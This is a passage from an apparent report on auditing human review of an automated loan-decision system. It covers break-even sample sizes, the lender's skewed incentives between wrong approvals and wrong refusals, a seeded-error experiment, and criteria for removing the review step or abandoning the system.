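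The review would break even if the selected fifth of the files contained only about 15 of the 50 errors, compared with ten in a random fifth. Finding 40 may be too much to hope for, but a rule based on disputed, estimated or badly matched entries should be able to find more than 15. The random sample of other files will show whether it does.

These figures leave out the harm to the applicant, who may lose a house because of a wrongful refusal. They also imply that the lender has nearly five times as much reason to look for wrong approvals as for wrong refusals. A lender that designs its review purely to save money will therefore neglect the errors that hurt applicants most. Supervisors can correct for this by asking for separate detection rates for wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

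### Redesign the step, remove it or stop using the system

If reviewers do poorly on the test, they may be missing errors because they can't see the sources, because they have too little time, or because nobody could find those errors from a file. The lender can test these explanations in a small experiment by randomly giving some reviewers the source records and more time. If they catch a larger share of the errors without making more false overrides, the lender should redesign the step to give all reviewers the records and extra time. The experiment needs about 80 seeded errors in each group to have a good chance of showing a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 80%.

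If review still lowers accuracy after a serious attempt at redesign, and the system works well alone, the lender should remove the routine human approval. It would then have to meet the legal conditions for automated decisions, which in the EU and the UK include human intervention for applicants who ask for it. The money it saves could pay for checks on data suppliers and for a few well-trained people to handle challenges to decisions. This would be more honest than keeping an approval the lender knows is useless, and it might give applicants a better hearing.

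The lender should stop using the system if too many errors remain even with the best review it can afford. It can judge this by comparing the system with a realistic alternative. If the current system and its reviewers together get 8% of applications wrong, and a simpler model without the doubtful data gets 6% wrong, the lender should switch, even if the current model did very well on past loans. It should also stop if it can't give applicants the true reasons for a refusal. And if so many decisive entries can't be traced that reviewers spend most of their time trying to verify them, the lender should stop using the system rather than pay for more reviewers.
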